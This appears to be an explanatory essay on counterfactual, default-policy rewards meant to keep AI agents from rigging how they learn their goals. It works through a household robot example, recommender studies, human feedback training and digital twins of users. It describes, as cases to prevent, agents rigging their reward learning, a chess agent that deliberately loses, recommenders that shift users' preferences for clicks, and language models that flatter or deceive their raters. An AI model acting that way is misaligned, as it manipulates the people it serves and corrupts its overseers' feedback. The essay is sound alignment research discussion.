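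$$T(h_m a)=\bar e(h_m)-\sum_o P(o\mid h_m a,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_m a o,\pi_0,\xi).$$

Here $\bar e(h_m)$ is the corrected expected reward function before the action. The sum is the reward function that the original process would produce on average if the agent took the action and then followed the default policy $\pi_0$. The correction cancels the difference between the two, so no action can change the average.

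Suppose a robot can either set itself to cooking or ask its owner, who is equally likely to say "cooking" or "tidying". The default is to set itself to cooking, so the expected reward function at the start is $R_C$, the reward function for cooking. Asking would lead on average to $\tfrac12R_C+\tfrac12R_T$, where $R_T$ is the reward function for tidying. The correction for asking is therefore $\tfrac12R_C-\tfrac12R_T$.

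| Owner's answer | Corrected reward function | Value of a meal | Value of a tidy house |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooking" | $\tfrac32R_C-\tfrac12R_T$ | 12 | −3 |
| "Tidying" | $\tfrac12R_C+\tfrac12R_T$ | 4 | 3 |

If the owner says "cooking", the robot gets a penalty for tidying, which nobody asked for. If the owner says "tidying", the robot cooks. A counterfactual reward with the same default also wouldn't depend on what the owner says, since it would reward cooking either way, but it wouldn't include the penalty for tidying.

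The correction does have the advantage of using only the probabilities of what the agent will observe, so it gives the same result for any two world models that make the same predictions. A designer who used it wouldn't have to decide whether the owner's choice was a late chance event or a fact that existed from the start.

But the correction guarantees only that the average reward function stays the same. The chess player that swaps its reward functions and loses on purpose already has an unriggable learning process, so every correction is zero and it keeps losing. Defining its reward by a default policy of leaving the reward functions alone gives it a reason to win.

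That protection takes more calculation. To judge each plan it considers, the agent outlined by Everitt and colleagues predicts the real outcome, infers what the user probably intends, predicts how the user would have responded to the default policy, and scores the real outcome with the resulting reward function. It should repeat this many times for each plan and average the results. An agent that plans with its current reward function and ignores future changes only has to predict the real outcome and score it. It also doesn't need a default policy, whereas the household robot's choice between tidying and cooking could depend entirely on which default its designer picked.

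## Can this reward be estimated for real people?

A counterfactual reward depends on what people would have done in circumstances that usually don't arise. To build an agent with such a reward, a designer needs a model of how people respond to the agent and a way to run the default policy inside that model. The designer also needs a way to check the model's predictions, which is hard because nobody observes what would have happened under the default policy.

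### Sampling an imagined owner

The procedure that Everitt and colleagues outline in an appendix is a Monte Carlo method, meaning that it estimates an average by drawing many random samples. The agent starts with the history so far, the default policy, a prior over what the user might really intend, and a predictive model. For each possible intention and each policy, the model gives the probabilities of future states of the world and of the reward functions the user would install. The agent then takes four steps for every policy $\pi$ it is considering:

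1. It samples a future in which it follows $\pi$, including the states, its own actions and the reward functions the user installs.
2. It joins this future to the real past, uses Bayes's rule to work out how probable each intention is given the whole sequence, and samples one intention.
3. It goes back to the first state and samples the reward functions that a user with this intention would have installed under the default policy.
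4. It scores the states from step 1 with the reward functions from step 3.

The score of one sample is

$$V^{\pi}=\sum_{i=t+1}^{m}R(S_i;\tilde\Theta_i),$$

where $t$ is the present turn, $m$ is the last turn, $S_i$ is the state from step 1 and $\tilde\Theta_i$ is the reward function from step 3. The agent follows the policy with the highest score.

In the household robot example, the default is to leave the owner alone. The robot has asked one neutral question, and the owner has answered "cooking". The example again assumes that questions only ever change answers from tidying to cooking, so 60 per cent of the owners who give this answer would also have chosen cooking if left alone. The kind of owner corresponds to the intention. In each sample, the robot draws one kind of owner and simulates leaving them alone. A meal scores 8 in 60 per cent of the samples and nothing in the rest, so its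 average approaches 4.8, while the average for a tidy house approaches 2.4.

Averaging many samples matters because, if the robot drew only one per plan, tidying would win outright 16 per cent of the time and tie with cooking another 24 per cent.

Step 3 carries over only the first state and the intention. If the model leaves out something else that affects the owner's choice, such as hunger, the late chance problem returns, and the robot may sample an answer that its owner didn't give.

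Relying on the user's intention also weakens an advantage of the method. The agent can observe the reward functions it has to predict, but it never observes the intention. A designer could define "intention" as whatever hidden trait best explains people's choices, without claiming that it is what they really want. I think this would keep the advantage, but the trait would have to capture everything that connects the real choice to the imagined one.

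The procedure also loops over every possible policy. With two actions, two possible observations and only ten turns, there are nearly $10^{308}$ plans for what to do after each sequence of observations. A practical version would have to search for a good policy without trying every one.

### Clicks from the person who first arrived

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees, are the nearest practical case. A platform already records what it showed people and what they clicked. It can also actually run a default policy, for example by showing random recommendations to a small random group of users. Manipulation is a concrete worry here too, since a recommender rewarded for clicks can earn more reward by making people's tastes more predictable.

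*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) describes a recommender whose posts change a user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks. If emotional users are easier to predict, the recommender has an incentive to show posts that stir up strong emotions. The paper's redesign rewards the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original opinions, so changing those opinions doesn't increase the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to choose posts that would have interested the user before their opinions changed.

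The click model must exclude the recommender's influence on what users click. Suppose new users click on 20 per cent of gardening posts and 10 per cent of angry political posts, but on 40 per cent of the angry posts after a week of seeing them. A model trained on all users' logs might predict 30 per cent for angry posts, so the recommender would show them from the first day. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually. That model would predict 10 per cent for angry posts, so the recommender would show gardening posts instead.

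This is close to a counterfactual reward with a default that leaves the user's opinions as they were. The drawback is that it makes no allowance for the user outgrowing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* calls this type of objective "initial reward" and gives the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot learns his preferences, it may keep encouraging them even if he would later have questioned them. Learning his preferences again might not help, because by then the chatbot may have entrenched the views he reports.

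### How tastes would have changed anyway

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, let the imagined user's preferences change. They wanted to predict before deployment how a recommender would alter people's preferences, and to penalize it for changes that look suspicious.

They trained a neural network on 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices each and kept another 2,500 to check it. The network takes the lists a user has seen and the items the user picked, and gives probabilities for the user's current preferences. A fixed rule, the choice model, converts preferences into the probability of picking each item on the next list. To simulate a new recommender, the program generates the list that recommender would show, samples a choice, adds both to the history and repeats.

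Carroll and colleagues define a few "safe shifts" in a user's preferences and treat large departures from them as a warning, rather than trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift, which is ideally how someone's preferences would change if they could access and take in all the content. No such person exists, so they use the preferences a user would have developed with random recommendations. The engagement that the recommender's real choices would get from a user with those preferences is a counterfactual reward, with random recommendation as the default policy.

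All the users in the test were simulated, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. An angle represented each user's taste, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could gain by shifting other users' tastes towards those angles. Carroll and colleagues compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximise the immediate score, with long-term ones. They trained one version of each on engagement alone and another on the sum of engagement and the two safe-shift scores, with equal weights.

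| Recommender | Engagement under actual preferences | Under original preferences | Under preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, all three scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

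The long-term recommender trained on engagement got the most engagement, but only by changing its users. Judged by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations, its choices had negative value. The penalized version avoided this and gave up almost 30 per cent of the engagement. Its high sum is less impressive than it looks, because Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximise that sum. Random recommendations weren't neutral either, since they moved the simulated users towards the opposite end of the range from where the other recommenders pushed them.

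The figures in the table come from recommenders that trained with the simulated users, and were calculated using exact knowledge of how those users change. A real platform would have only the learned model. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained long-term recommenders inside that model and compared the model's estimates with the true values. The next table gives the results for the counterfactual score, which is based on random recommendations.

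| Long-term recommender trained inside the learned model | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 1.48 | −1.83 |
| All three scores | 4.41 | 4.43 |

The estimate was almost perfect for the recommender that kept users close to the safe shifts, but it had the wrong sign for the one that moved them far away. I suspect the network was trained on too few users in that condition. The estimates still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but only because the true gap was so large.

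The choice model is another weak point, since a designer has to supply it. When Carroll and colleagues used a wrong one, the network also predicted choices less well. A platform can observe choices even though it can't observe preferences, so it could use poor predictions as a sign that the choice model is wrong. They caution that real people change in more complicated ways than their simulated users, for example when their beliefs about the world change. They also caution that they picked a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded.

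### A rough default can still remove the incentive

In their paper on path-specific objectives, also from 2022, Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to predict how a delicate part of the world, such as users' preferences, would develop under a default policy. They tried each one on their simulated recommender.

| Method | How it worked in the recommender test |
|---|---|
| Simulate a default policy | Calculate users' preferences after random recommendations |
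| Assume a rule for how the delicate part changes | Make each user's favourite topic slightly more attractive at every step |
| Hold the delicate part fixed | Keep the preferences users had at the start |

Over 100 runs, all three methods slowed the change in users' preferences by similar amounts. Simulating a default policy did slightly better than the two shortcuts, and none of the methods added more than 15 per cent to the training time.

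This isn't evidence that the estimates were accurate, because any prediction removes the incentive to manipulate the delicate part as long as it doesn't depend on what the agent does. A poor estimate of the default can therefore make an agent just as unwilling to rig its reward as a good one. Accuracy still matters because the agent will pursue whatever reward the estimate describes.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine the effects their objective depends on. They could calculate these effects because they had written the simulation. For real people, a designer would also have to decide which variables belong in the causal diagram, find a way to observe states of mind such as beliefs, and make an ethical judgement about what counts as delicate.

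The work that followed has been more theoretical than practical. In 2024, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* found flaws in all eight of the objectives it compared, not only in the natural shifts reward. One alternative requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In most of the examples, only an AI that does nothing can meet this condition. Another accepts a policy $\pi$ only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person might come to have:

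$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as a person in state of mind $\theta$ would judge it. The test allows an AI to change people if every version of them would approve, as they might approve of a good teacher. But for Bob, whom the AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist, only inaction passes.

Ward and colleagues describe extending user models from toy environments to real systems as future work, and they say the same of path-specific objectives. None of the work described here includes a deployed system that uses a default-policy reward. The nearest examples are recommenders with simulated users.

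### Do language models learn to manipulate the people who rate them?

Companies commonly train language models with human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that this resembles judging a whole conversation by the person's opinion at the end, including any opinion the model has talked them into. Such training could therefore reward a model for flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

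The recent evidence is suggestive but indirect. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites earlier findings that deceptive behaviour persists after safety training and after training with human feedback. These findings show that feedback doesn't reliably remove deception, but they don't show that it teaches deception.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) studied warmth, a quality that users might well reward. Training for warmth raised the models' rate of wrong answers by 7.60 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 10.98 points when the user also stated a belief. The extra errors in the second case are a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. But the researchers trained for warmth directly and not on users' ratings, so the experiment doesn't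 show whether training on ratings would have had the same result.

A direct test would measure manipulation before and after training on feedback. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers one possible measure. It reports experiments in which people in the United States, Britain and India talked to an AI about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. They did not compare models with and without feedback training, so the experiments do not show whether training on real users' feedback teaches current models to manipulate those users.

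Whether a model has flattered the people who rate it affects how well a designer can estimate a default-policy reward, as well as whether anyone needs one. Ratings from flattered people are poor evidence of what they would have chosen without the flattery. A designer would need some ratings from people whom the model hadn't yet influenced, just as fitting the click model requires posts that the platform offered individually.

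### Predicting one particular person

Training with simulated people would require fewer ratings from real people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of misalignment in language models that compete for audiences, describes a growing body of work that finds this promising. But a counterfactual reward is defined by a particular person's choice, so the simulation has to resemble that person. Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a language model meant to answer as one real person would.

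Some results look encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises a study that built twins from interviews and tested them on the General Social Survey, an American opinion questionnaire. The twins' normalised accuracy was 0.83, or 0.86 with survey answers added. This measure divides a twin's accuracy by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means the twin predicts a person as well as the person's own earlier answers do. However, a model given only demographic facts scored 0.74, and the interview-based twins scored 0.66 on economic games.

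Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected answers from 2,058 Americans. Each person answered 500 questions, 88 of which the researchers held back for testing (*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, 2026). According to *Synthetic Personalities*, digital twins got about 72 per cent of the answers right, for a normalised accuracy of 0.88. Together, these figures imply that people repeated their own answers only about 82 per cent of the time. A reward based on one imagined answer would include that inconsistency, even if the twin were perfect.

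A twin can also be highly accurate while capturing little about its person. If 70 per cent of owners would choose tidying, a twin that always answers "tidying" is right 70 per cent of the time without using any information about the individual owner. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found something close to this in a large set of studies. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the real people, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

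*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality and similarly found that many models had a low average error because their predictions stayed close to what is typical of people. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also warns that a simulated person can give plausible answers that the real person wouldn't give.

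One way to use an unreliable twin is to accept its answer only when it is confident. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) did this with paid survey workers. The twin answered if the model gave its answer a probability above 75 per cent. Otherwise it passed the question to the worker, as it did 48.9 per cent of the time. On a seven-point scale, the twins' average error was 1.22 points over all the questions and 0.97 on those they did not pass on.

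A household robot could also ask its owner whenever the twin's prediction was uncertain. But the owner's answer would only be evidence of what they would have chosen under the default, whereas the worker's answer settles a survey question. All these studies test twins against answers people actually gave. Predicting what someone would have said in circumstances they never faced is probably harder, and a whole reward function is more complicated than a questionnaire.

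### What a wrong prediction does to the reward

Suppose the robot has a twin that predicts whether its owner, left alone, would choose tidying or cooking. As before, 70 per cent of owners would choose tidying and value a tidy house at 6, while the rest would choose cooking and value a meal at 8. The twin is equally accurate for both kinds of owner.

| Chance that the twin is right | Score if the robot allows for errors | Score if the robot always believes the twin |
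|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 100% | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Without a twin, the robot could score 4.2 by tidying for everybody. If the twin is right less than about 64 per cent of the time, a robot that allows for the twin's errors ignores it and tidies for everybody. A robot that always treats its twin as correct scores below 4.2 in the first row, although it estimates its score at 6.6 in every row.

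The twin that always predicts "tidying" is also right about 70 per cent of owners, but the robot earns 4.2 with it, compared with 4.6 in the second row. A designer therefore can't tell from a twin's overall accuracy alone whether it is useful, and also needs to know how often it is right about the owners who differ from the majority.

These errors don't give the robot a reason to manipulate its owner, since the owner's real behaviour can't change what a fixed twin predicts. But they can mislead its planning more than the table suggests. The table has only two plans, while a capable agent may compare thousands and pick the one with the highest estimated reward. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the twin's rating of each is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top-rated plan will then look about 3.2 points better than it is. The errors in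 the recommender simulation were worse than random, because the learned model overrated the recommender that had changed its users most.

A designer can reduce this problem by testing the chosen plan on data that wasn't used to choose it. A recommender platform could give random recommendations to a new group of users, ask them to rate the posts its new system would have shown, and compare their ratings with the predicted ones. This would show whether the estimates were too high on average, but not which users' ratings the model had predicted inaccurately.
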